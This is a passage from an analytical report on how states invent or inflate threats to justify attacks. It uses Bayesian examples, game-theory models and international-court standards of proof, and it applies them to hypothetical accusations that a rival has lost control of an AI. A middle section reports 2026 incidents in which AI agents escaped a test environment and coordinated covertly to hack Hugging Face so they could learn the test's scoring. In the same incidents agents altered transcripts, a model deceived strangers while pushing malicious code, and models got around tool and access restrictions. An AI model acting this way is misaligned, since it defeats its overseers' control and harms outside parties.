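Jervis's comparison is good evidence against the idea that analysts simply wrote what they were told, but it does not rule out a weaker influence. Analysts already had reasons to suspect that Iraq had weapons and few to suspect an alliance with al-Qaeda, so pressure could have affected the first judgment without changing the second. Jervis accepts that politics affected the later work. He finds it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was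 cooperating and inspectors were finding nothing. His explanation for the American side is that by the end of 2002 officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped doing serious work on the question.

### Why famous cases cannot tell us how often such claims are false

This report covers Tonkin, Iraq and the Ukrainian laboratories because the claims about them were false or unsupported, so these cases do not show that most such claims are false. People investigate wars that went badly, and, as Jervis writes, successes "appear self-validating". If American troops had found active weapons programmes in Iraq, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too confident or had exaggerated the reliability of their sources.

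Lists of notorious cases also leave out false alarms that came to nothing, such as the second naval incident of September 1964. Greenberg similarly complains that Schuessler's book covers three wars that presidents got but leaves out those they failed to get, such as the bombing of Syria that Barack Obama abandoned in 2013. The famous cases help explain how a false claim comes to be accepted, but measuring how often accusations are false would also require counting the true warnings and the forgotten alarms, which none of these scholars has done.

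### An illustration: how much should one accusation count?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of the situations in which a state might accuse another of a dangerous emergency are real emergencies. Some state announces a real emergency 90 percent of the time. When there is no emergency, some state announces one anyway 5 percent of the time, through error or dishonesty. An independent inspector then checks, and confirms 90 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false ones. Out of 100,000 situations:

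| What an outsider knows | Real emergencies | False ones | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| A state has made the accusation | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| The independent check confirms it | 810 | 495 | 62% |
| The independent check does not confirm it | 90 | 4,455 | 2% |

The accusing state correctly reports nine out of ten real emergencies, but its accusation is probably false. Real emergencies are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct accusations, even if the false-alarm rate is low. The accusation is still useful evidence, because it raises the probability of a real emergency about fifteenfold.

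The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 10 percent of situations were real emergencies, the accusation would be true about two times in three. If outsiders expected a false announcement 20 percent of the time instead of 5, because the accusing state had a strong motive to attack, the chance that the accusation was true would drop from 15 percent to about 4.

The independent check helps because it is nine times as likely to confirm a real emergency as a false one. Among the accusations, 900 are real and 4,950 are false, so the odds that an accusation is real are 2 to 11. If the check confirms it, the odds rise to 18 to 11, a probability of 62 percent. Confirmation by a second independent check of the same quality would raise this to about 94 percent.

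Another report from the same source is much weaker evidence. Its value depends on how much more likely the source is to repeat the story if it is true than if it is false, and people who have told a story usually repeat it either way. Suppose a defector is twice as likely to describe an emergency if there is one as if there isn't. His account raises the probability of an emergency from 15 percent to about 26 percent. If his statement then circulates in ten reports, and an analyst mistakes them for ten separate witnesses, the analyst will double the odds ten times and become more than 99 percent certain, when the correct figure is still about 26 percent. The many reports based on Curveball's statements carried this risk, as did the single translation behind several of McNamara's five points. Repetition is useful mainly because it gives investigators more details to check and the source more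 chances to contradict himself.

None of this establishes how likely a threat must be before a government attacks. After 11 September, Dick Cheney said that even a 1 percent chance of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction had to be treated as a certainty, according to the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues. In this illustration, a government following that rule could attack before anyone had made an accusation, and it would attack even after the inspector had failed to confirm the emergency, because a 2 percent chance would remain.

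### An illustration: when does inventing a threat pay?

The second example concerns a government that knows its claim is false. Let G be what it gains from the attack, C the penalty it suffers if somebody exposes the claim beforehand, and d the chance of that happening. Exposure beforehand also prevents the attack. Inventing the threat pays only if

(1 − d)G > dC

or, rearranged, only if d is less than G/(G + C). If the penalty is as large as the gain, the government should invent the threat whenever the chance of early exposure is below 50 percent. If the penalty is three times the gain, the chance has to be below 25 percent.

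Exposure after the attack works differently because the government keeps G. Let e be the chance of such exposure and L the penalty for it. The condition becomes (1 − d)(G − eL) > dC. If a later inquiry is certain to uncover the truth (e = 1) but the penalty is only a tenth of the gain, the government still comes out ahead by nine-tenths of the gain. A later inquiry can by itself deter a false claim only if the penalty it brings is about as large as the gain from the war.

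Leaders often face little penalty later for making false claims. Mearsheimer writes that in foreign policy "success excuses lying", and Caverley concludes from Schuessler's cases that leaders suffer for losing wars, not for lying about them. Disclosure can also take decades. The NSA's study of the Tonkin intercepts became public 41 years after the bombing. Bush did lose some credibility over Iraq. In a July 2003 poll cited by Kaufmann, 50 percent of Americans said they would be less likely to accept such claims from him in future, while 45 percent said they would be as likely as before.

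The formula fits fabricated claims best. A leader who believes his own claim sees no risk of exposure, so the penalty does not deter him, though an early check could still show him he is wrong. An inflated claim is harder to expose than an invented one because part of it is true. A government with several pretexts can switch to another if one is exposed. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials announced an alleged Russian plan for a fake video, and Putin gave other reasons for invading. In such cases d is the chance that exposure stops the attack, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody disproves a particular claim.

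### How rational states could attack by mistake

Some economists and political scientists have asked whether a false alarm could lead to war even if nobody lied or reasoned badly. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that might arm and a rival that might attack first to stop it. If the rival can see whether the state is arming, the threat of attack deters the state and there is no war. If the rival can't see, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons only once it has them. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. In a summary for the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro offer this as an alternative to the common view that misperception and other irrational behaviour caused the Iraq war.

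*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds inspections. In their model, a weaker state secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it does not, it can prove this by opening its facilities, and the stronger state will leave it alone. But some governments would rather be attacked than suffer the humiliation of opening up, and the stronger state cannot tell whether it faces one of them. The stronger state's intelligence is right with a known probability. It would prefer not to attack a state without a bomb, but it considers leaving a bomb in place worse.

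In Jelnov and colleagues' worked example, the intelligence is right 80 percent of the time, and governments that refuse inspection build the bomb 82 percent of the time. Because most governments that refuse are building a bomb, a correct report that there is none lowers the stronger state's estimate of the chance of a bomb only from 82 percent to about 53, by Bayes' rule. With the payoffs chosen for the example, the stronger state is then indifferent between attacking and holding back, and in equilibrium it attacks 37.5 percent of the time. It always attacks when the intelligence wrongly reports a bomb. A government that has no bomb but refuses inspection therefore faces an attack half the time.

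Better intelligence makes the stronger state less aggressive. Once its intelligence is accurate enough, the weaker state seldom builds a bomb because it expects to be caught. The stronger state then never attacks after a report of no bomb, and hesitates even after a report of one because it suspects an error. The weaker state benefits too, and Jelnov and colleagues point out that it could gain by leaking accurate information about itself to its enemy. A companion paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), considers a government that has no bomb and may want to provoke an attack to win support at home. The stronger state again sometimes attacks after its intelligence has correctly found no bomb.

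These models explain how honest fear can lead to a needless attack, but they explain pretexts poorly. The stronger state in the 2017 model loses by attacking a country that has no bomb, so it has no reason to pretend that one exists. Better intelligence would not stop an attacker that wants territory or a change of government.

Iraq also fits the 2017 model less well than the paper suggests. The paper treats Saddam as a ruler who refused full inspection to keep up the illusion that he might have weapons. The Iraq Survey Group thought much the same, but Mearsheimer finds no evidence in the public record that Saddam tried to create such an illusion, and notes that Saddam said several times that he had no such weapons. In the model, opening the facilities also settles whether a state has weapons, but it could not settle this for Iraq after the country had secretly destroyed its weapons.

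### The cost of disbelief

An outsider who disbelieved every accusation until somebody proved it would be right 85 percent of the time in the first illustration, but would dismiss all 900 true warnings.

This kind of error has harmed states before. Ahead of the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria intended to attack, but interpreted it to fit a fixed belief that they would not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) regards the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as another example of this error. In both cases the mistake was over-confidence in a theory about the enemy, which did not require anyone to lie to Israel.

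The earlier false claims did matter over Ukraine. From late 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Russia might invade, and some allies did not believe them, partly because of Iraq. The illustration shows how reasonable people could make this mistake. An outsider who decided after Iraq that false American alarms were four times as common as he had thought would lower the chance he gave a new alarm of being true from 15 percent to 4, even if that alarm was correct. Nobody knows whether Russia would have held back if every ally had believed the warnings, but governments that doubted them had less reason to prepare. The false claims about Iraq may therefore have harmed Ukraine.

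How much an outsider should doubt such a claim depends on how bad each of the two errors would be compared with the other. With the numbers above, supporting an attack based on an unchecked accusation makes sense only if ignoring a real emergency would be at least five and a half times as bad as attacking over a false one. After one independent confirmation, it makes sense even if ignoring the emergency would be only about 0.6 times as bad. People who fear a catastrophe may think that even the first condition is easily met. They would still benefit from a check that could finish before the danger became irreversible, because it would prevent most of the 4,950 needless attacks. If the check takes longer than that, the outsider has to decide while the chance that the emergency is real is still 15 percent.

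## Would an AI emergency be easier to invent?

A state that accused a rival of losing control of an AI would probably insist that there was no time to check. Whether a false claim succeeded would depend on what the state alleged. An AI that had spread across the internet would leave traces on computers in many countries, so it would be harder to invent than a naval battle at night. A small failure inside one foreign laboratory would be much easier to exaggerate, and there have been several real failures since the summer of 2026 that a state could use this way.

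### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know whose model it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still described the attacker as unidentified. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in during a test of their hacking skills.

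OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet and had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then went to Hugging Face for material that would help them cheat. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 AI agents, each with its own task, found a way to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

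The incident showed that AI agents could escape from a closed test, organise themselves and attack an outside company for days before their developer noticed. But it did not show that the agents were impossible to stop, since OpenAI began shutting down the test runs after a security alert on 19 July, and it deactivated the experimental model that had led the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

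An accuser would have to invent very little. It could announce that hundreds of AIs had broken out of a laboratory, attacked another company and falsified the records of what they had done, while senior staff suspected nothing. Even the claim about records has a basis, because METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed, though only on a small scale. The accuser would leave out the test, the reduced safeguards and the shutdown. It could also quote people who did not want a war. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, uses the same phrase and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

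The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI noticed odd traffic on 28 July, stopped every run within about an hour and found no resulting harm.

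AISI stressed that no model had escaped. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The test did show that a model would deceive strangers to finish a task, although nobody had told it to. The model may have thought that everyone it met was part of the simulation, which would excuse it only partly at best. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often gave bad reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

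AISI belongs to a government department, so an accuser could announce that a British government AI had attacked civilians. This would be close to literally true, but it would imply that Britain had ordered the attack or been unable to stop it. A milder exaggeration appeared within two days, when Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported the details soberly but under a subheading in which the models "went rogue".

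Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes smaller failures. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They had also used link-shortening services to evade the limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. Overstepping limits in this way is far less serious than a model acting in ways its staff cannot stop.

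Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. If a Chinese company had published the same report, American officials could truthfully announce that a Chinese AI had acted without permission on American government websites and that its maker refused to name them all. In a crisis, few people would ask how much damage the AI had done.

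Even careful analysts can disagree about how serious these incidents were. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated the summer's cases level 2 on its five-level warning scale, and complained that most commentary was either very alarmist or too dismissive. But IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) uses the worst AISI case as an example of three separate warning signs. The full version of the scale, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out for IST in February, lists three or more signs in a single case as one mark of level 4. A hostile analyst could therefore use IST's own work to defend a higher rating than IST chose.

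Officials can also attach a real incident to a plan they already have. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government order developers to shut down their most powerful models. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The sponsors did nothing wrong, since the break-in was real and relevant to their bill. But a government that already planned a strike could use an incident in the same way, as Johnson used the attack at Pleiku. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life with advanced AI, so such a government might not have to wait long for one.

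### What would help a false accuser

Companies hold most of the evidence about what their models have done. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on records the company gave them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their published report, though the investigators promised to say where it had cut anything important. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI tools they called "often-unreliable". A foreign government would not normally get even this much access. It would have to rely on spies and intercepted messages, which it could refuse to show anyone else.

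Few people are qualified to judge such evidence. In 2002 the US government employed its own centrifuge experts, who were right about the aluminium tubes, but the CIA overruled them. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so an accusing state could dismiss the accused laboratory's experts as interested parties, although its own experts would have interests too.

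A denial from the accused state would prove little. Suppose a state in full control of its AI would deny the charge 99 percent of the time, and a state that had lost control would deny it 90 percent of the time, out of embarrassment or fear of attack. In the earlier illustration, the chance that the emergency was real was 15 percent after a single accusation. A denial would lower it only to about 14 percent.

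An honest denial could also be wrong. One team at OpenAI saw agents using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Since a developer can overlook an incident for seven months, its government can hardly be certain on the first day of a crisis that a denial is correct.

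Evidence of an AI emergency would be easier to forge than the Niger papers, which careless errors exposed as fakes. A forger with a good language model could avoid such mistakes, and computer logs have no stamp or signature for an expert to examine. The agents' own tampering would also make real logs easier to dismiss. If an accused state published its logs to clear itself, the accuser could reply that the AI had doctored them.

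The accuser could also say that waiting was too dangerous. AI agents act quickly, and the attack on Hugging Face was over before the public knew which company's models were responsible. Some real emergencies might not allow outsiders even a week to investigate. This is the main difference from Iraq, where a few more months of inspections would have done very little harm.

### What would get in the way

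*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the data centres behind advanced AI are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. An accuser could not invent one the way Curveball invented mobile laboratories, because other countries' satellites would show an empty field. But a satellite can't show what software a building is running, or whether the staff still control it. A visible site might even help the accuser, who could show the public a photograph of a real building and make false claims about what is happening inside.

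False claims about events on the internet are easier to catch, because private companies and researchers watch it constantly and no single government controls what all of them publish. The real cases left evidence with people who had no part in the tests. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI's models also used accounts on four other services, whose owners could check their own records. IST describes a separate incident in which a software package published by an Anthropic model ran on fifteen computers belonging to strangers.

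Other countries can therefore quickly discredit a false claim that an AI is spreading. Suppose investigators in any one country would have a 50 percent chance of detecting a spreading system within a day. If five countries looked independently, the chance that all five miss it would be about 3 percent (0.5^5). Five reports of nothing unusual would lower the probability of a real emergency from 15 percent to about half a percent. The searches would not be fully independent, since investigators use similar tools and a capable AI might know how to avoid them all. Even so, five such reports would be much better evidence than the accused state's denial.

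Traces help less in deciding whom to blame. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and still could not tell whose model was behind it. For five days a government could have blamed a laboratory in almost any country, and only OpenAI had the records to contradict it. An accuser with skilled hackers could also stage an attack from rented computers inside the accused state, a digital version of the plan for a fake Cuban attack on Guantanamo.

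A state that lied carefully would avoid saying that the AI had spread. It could allege that the AI had seized control of the data centre it runs in, or that staff expected it to break out within hours. Outsiders would then not expect to find traces abroad, so finding none would not disprove the claim. Unlike Russia with its dirty bomb story, the state could also keep the data centre's location secret until its missiles had landed.

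### Who would want to make the claim?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly disrupting the model's training, then physically attack data centres if that failed.

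Loss of control is one of two reasons for sabotage under MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the proposal's creators as writing that "if the rival state loses control, survival is threatened". They add that survival is also threatened if the rival keeps control of a sufficiently powerful AI. An accused state that disproves the first charge by showing it has a very powerful system firmly under control therefore provides evidence for the second.

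Jason Ross Arnold's objection, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states cannot watch one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. He gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count but may say little about how close a state is to superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less of all three.
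- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites are doing the work.
- Spying on a rival's AI is itself provocative, because the same spies can steal its secrets.

Arnold fears that American officials could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new method and fall too far behind to catch up. He also expects states to spread disinformation that understates their own progress. A false accusation would exaggerate the danger instead, but the same uncertainty would help it, because nobody could rely on a rival's claim to have made little progress.

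Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to discuss red lines, escalate in steps and build ways to verify one another's projects, which should make a mistaken attack less likely. They also think that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react. If they are right, an accuser who says there are only hours left to stop a rival's sprint to superintelligence deserves suspicion. An escaped system could still do harm much sooner.

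This is a fair answer to Arnold on honest mistakes, but it is weaker against dishonest claims. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand the stakes better, and predict that states will then have little difficulty justifying it at home and abroad. If they are right, a state would also find it easier to justify an attack with a false story. The deliberately vague red lines they defend have the same drawback. A vague line may deter a rival who can't tell how far it is safe to go, but it also lets the accuser decide afterwards that the rival crossed it.

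On the other hand, MAIM could work without a public accusation. Hendrycks and Khoja note that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. A government that secretly corrupts a rival's software doesn't need to explain itself to voters or to the Security Council. It needs a pretext mainly for a visible attack, such as a missile strike.

Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues warned that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He says neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, so the fear behind MAIM may not yet be strong enough to make leaders attack. But he expects a long series of alarming incidents, including some losses of control, and each would give a frightened or opportunistic government grounds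 it could cite for attacking.

The most direct research on whether states would fight over AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It examines three scenarios involving AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. An attack by a state trying to preserve its monopoly on such AI seemed more likely than an attack to stop another state from gaining a monopoly. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

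The odds of war depend heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI sums up the paper's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It describes a dilemma, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them more willing to attack. A government that wanted support for a strike would therefore have a reason to exaggerate both how powerful the rival's system was and how badly the rival's staff had lost control of it.

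If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the state in the lead is the most likely accuser. Loss of control would be a good pretext for it, because saying that a careless rival had endangered everyone would sound much better than admitting to attacking a competitor for catching up. The claim would also be plausible, since a state that is behind may well cut corners on safety.

A low probability of war over AI does not make a false AI claim equally unlikely. Burdette and Demelash studied states that attack because of AI, but a government that wants territory or a change of regime can also use AI as a pretext. The chance of its doing so depends on ordinary rivalries, which already produce wars. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is also less reassuring about actions short of war. In its model of the AI race, sabotage by both sides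 is the dominant outcome, although shared dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

Companies can also have a motive to exaggerate. SiliconANGLE reported that some commentators suspected OpenAI of publicising the Hugging Face break-in to show off its technology while a rival's model was getting the attention. There is no good evidence for this, and the incident interrupted OpenAI's training of its latest models. But a laboratory that boasts about how dangerous its system is makes foreign accusations easier to make.

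### From a stray password to a strike

In an imaginary case, a laboratory in the accused state is testing an AI agent on a programming task. During the night the agent finds a password that somebody left in a public file, uses it to enter a university server in another country and copies some data. An engineer notices nine hours later, stops the agent and warns the university. She also writes to a colleague: "It got out overnight. We don't know yet what else it touched." The accusing state's intelligence service intercepts this message.

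| Who speaks | What they say | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence analyst, in a summary | An AI got out of the laboratory and entered a foreign network. Staff do not know what else it reached. | The shutdown is missing, and "don't know yet" has become "do not know". |
| A minister, to reporters | The laboratory has lost control of an AI that is attacking foreign networks. It may have copied itself. | One intrusion has become a continuing attack, and the minister has added a possibility that nobody has ruled out. |
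| The head of government, on television | An uncontrolled AI is spreading from this data centre. The government there cannot stop it, and every hour adds to the danger. | The possibility has become a fact, with a target and a deadline. |

The analyst may have acted in good faith, since the intercepted message did not mention the shutdown. The minister has inflated the claim but could defend the words "lost control" under broader definitions of the term. The head of government's speech is false. It is a fabrication if the leader knows that the engineer stopped the agent, but a leader who has heard only the minister's version may believe it. No one person has to invent the whole story. The doubts about Curveball were lost in much the same way.

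Outsiders could disprove much of this within a day or two. The university's records would show a single intrusion and when it ended, and the laboratory could show when it had stopped the agent. But finding clean computers, however many, would not disprove the claim that the AI may have copied itself. An accuser could make only that claim and still argue for a strike.

Allies would do better to ask what the strike would achieve, which they can do without seeing any secret intelligence. If the AI has already spread, bombing the data centre will not remove the copies elsewhere. If it is still confined to the building, the staff can cut the power, so bombing makes most sense when they cannot or will not do so. Bombing might also deprive a spreading AI of its most powerful computers, but then the accuser should be able to explain why the AI needs those computers more than any others. In the imaginary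 case, the head of government has said that the AI is spreading, which undermines the simplest argument for bombing the place it started from.

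## What must a state prove in law before it attacks?

A state does not have to prove its case to anyone before it attacks. International lawyers have worked out standards of evidence for the use of force, but the attacking government is the first to apply them, and judges see the evidence only if somebody can bring a case, usually years later. In the imaginary case of the stray password, the head of government could bomb the data centre that night and would only have to report it by letter to the UN Security Council the next morning.

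### A letter to the Security Council

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it immediately to the Security Council. The state decides what to write and does not have to attach any evidence. The Council does not have to discuss the report or decide whether it is true. Russia reported its invasion of Ukraine by sending the Council the text of Putin's speech of 24 February 2022.

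The United States sent two such letters after attacking Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in October 1987 and April 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war. In the 1988 letter it claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had recently made the mines found where an American warship had been damaged. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 2003, more than fifteen years after the letter, the judges ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the mine that damaged the ship.

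The letters are still useful because they commit a government to an account that judges can later compare with the evidence. A missing letter can also count against a government. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the judges noted that Washington had never reported its operations to the Council as self-defence, and treated this as a sign of whether it believed there had been an armed attack.

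### What the Court has required

The International Court of Justice (1949) first considered this kind of evidence after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel, in October 1946. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers. The Court did not decide whether he was honest, because even if he was, he had not seen where the mines went. It held that such a serious charge required more certainty than Britain had offered.

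The judges nevertheless held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn the ships. Albania watched the channel closely, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. The judges held that outsiders may rely more on inference, provided it leaves no reasonable doubt, because they can seldom collect direct evidence inside another state. A government's control of its territory does not prove that it knows everything that happens there or shift the burden of proof onto it. But the government may have to explain what happened, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing.

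A state that suspects a closed foreign laboratory of losing control of an AI is in much the same position as Britain in the Corfu Channel case. It could argue from circumstantial evidence, and the accused state would owe it more than a bare denial. But the judges were deciding whether Albania owed compensation, which is very different from approving an attack. They also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission three weeks after the explosions, although Britain said it needed the mines as evidence. By the same reasoning, a state could not lawfully send troops into a foreign laboratory to find out whether its suspicions were correct.

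In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador when it mined Nicaraguan waters and armed the Contra rebels. The International Court of Justice (1986) held that this defence required an armed attack by Nicaragua. The evidence showed that some weapons had passed through Nicaragua to Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, but did not show that the government was responsible. The court added that even if the government had supplied the weapons, this would not have been an armed attack. A claim can therefore be true but describe an act too minor to justify force, as would almost certainly be the case if an AI agent copied data from a foreign university.

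In the oil platforms case, the Court examined secret technical evidence more closely. In February 2003, two weeks after Powell had shown the Security Council satellite pictures of Iraq, American lawyers showed the Court similar pictures of alleged Iranian missile sites. They wanted to prove that Iran had fired the missile that hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker flying the American flag, three days before the first attack on the platforms. The International Court of Justice (2003) found the pictures too unclear, even with help from both sides' experts. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he did so ten years later, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the direction of flight.

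The United States also cited shipping organisations and journals that had blamed Iran. The judges repeated a warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports may come from a single source, and are then no more reliable than that source. Curveball's reports had the same problem. The evidence about the mine was stronger, because other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time.

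American lawyers argued that a government acting in good faith deserved some discretion in judging what its security required. The Court replied that the test of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". It noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that attacking them had not been necessary. A state that bombed a foreign laboratory without first complaining to its government would face the same objection. The United States lost this argument but owed Iran nothing, because the judges found that the attacks had not breached the commercial treaty under which Iran had sued.

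In 2005 the Court ruled on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the Armed Activities case. Uganda blamed the Congolese government for attacks by a rebel group and offered press reports and witness statements. The Court rejected this evidence because it was not "weighty and convincing".

### How strong must the evidence be?

In none of these cases did the judges say exactly how much proof a claim of self-defence needs. In the oil platforms case, Judge Thomas Buergenthal complained that his colleagues had called the evidence insufficient without saying what would have been enough. The lawyer James Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, describes four standards that international courts have used:

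- Prima facie: some evidence points towards the claim.
- Balance of probabilities: the claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing: the claim is substantially more likely true than not.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the claim is virtually certain.

Green infers from the judges' wording that they required clear and convincing evidence of an armed attack in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases. In Armed Activities, they seem to have switched between this standard and a lower one for the same kind of claim. He admits that inferring a standard from word choice is risky. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, finds that the Court demands conclusive evidence for grave allegations and is more flexible in other cases.

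The American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell has argued for years that states should have clear and convincing evidence before they use force in self-defence. A balance of probabilities is too weak because war kills people and cannot be undone, while proof beyond reasonable doubt is too much to ask of a state under attack. She also points out that the US government has repeatedly claimed to meet a similar standard. According to Green, she cites US claims of "compelling" or "convincing" evidence for bombing Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. These examples show how governments think they should describe their evidence, but not that the evidence was good.

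Critics object that the standard is unworkable when the evidence is secret and time is short. A government may be unable to publish an intercepted message without losing its source, and a state that waits for convincing proof may be hit first. The law professor Matthew Waxman has argued for a more flexible test of reasonableness for attacks on states that might have weapons of mass destruction. On secrecy, Green answers that a government can release the evidence after the attack. Later disclosure gives a government some reason to be careful, but it does not help people bombed by mistake.

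Lawyers do not attach percentages to these standards, but suppose that "clear and convincing" means at least 75 percent likely to be true. In the earlier illustration of a rare emergency, an accusation alone was 15 percent likely to be true and would meet this standard only after two independent confirmations. A 75 percent threshold makes sense if attacking over a false emergency is three times as bad as ignoring a real one. Someone who thinks ignoring a real AI emergency would be ten times as bad as a mistaken attack would set the threshold at about 9 percent, so the accusation alone would be enough.

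This argument for a low standard has a weakness. If a bare accusation were enough, states that wanted to attack would make more accusations, and each one would be less likely to be true. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require only "credible evidence" before a state acted against a forbidden AI project, which sounds closer to the bottom of Green's list than to O'Connell's standard.

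Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake can excuse an attack. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down. The United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has tentatively suggested excusing honest and reasonable mistakes when forces on the spot must react at once. This might cover the sailors who fired at radar contacts in the Gulf of Tonkin, but it would hardly cover the air strike that Washington ordered hours later. A planned strike on a data centre would be even harder to excuse.

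### The factory in Khartoum

The closest precedent for bombing a laboratory on secret technical evidence is the American attack on the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On 20 August President Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on al-Shifa and on al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan. The same day, the United States reported to the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence and had struck a facility "being used to produce chemical weapons".

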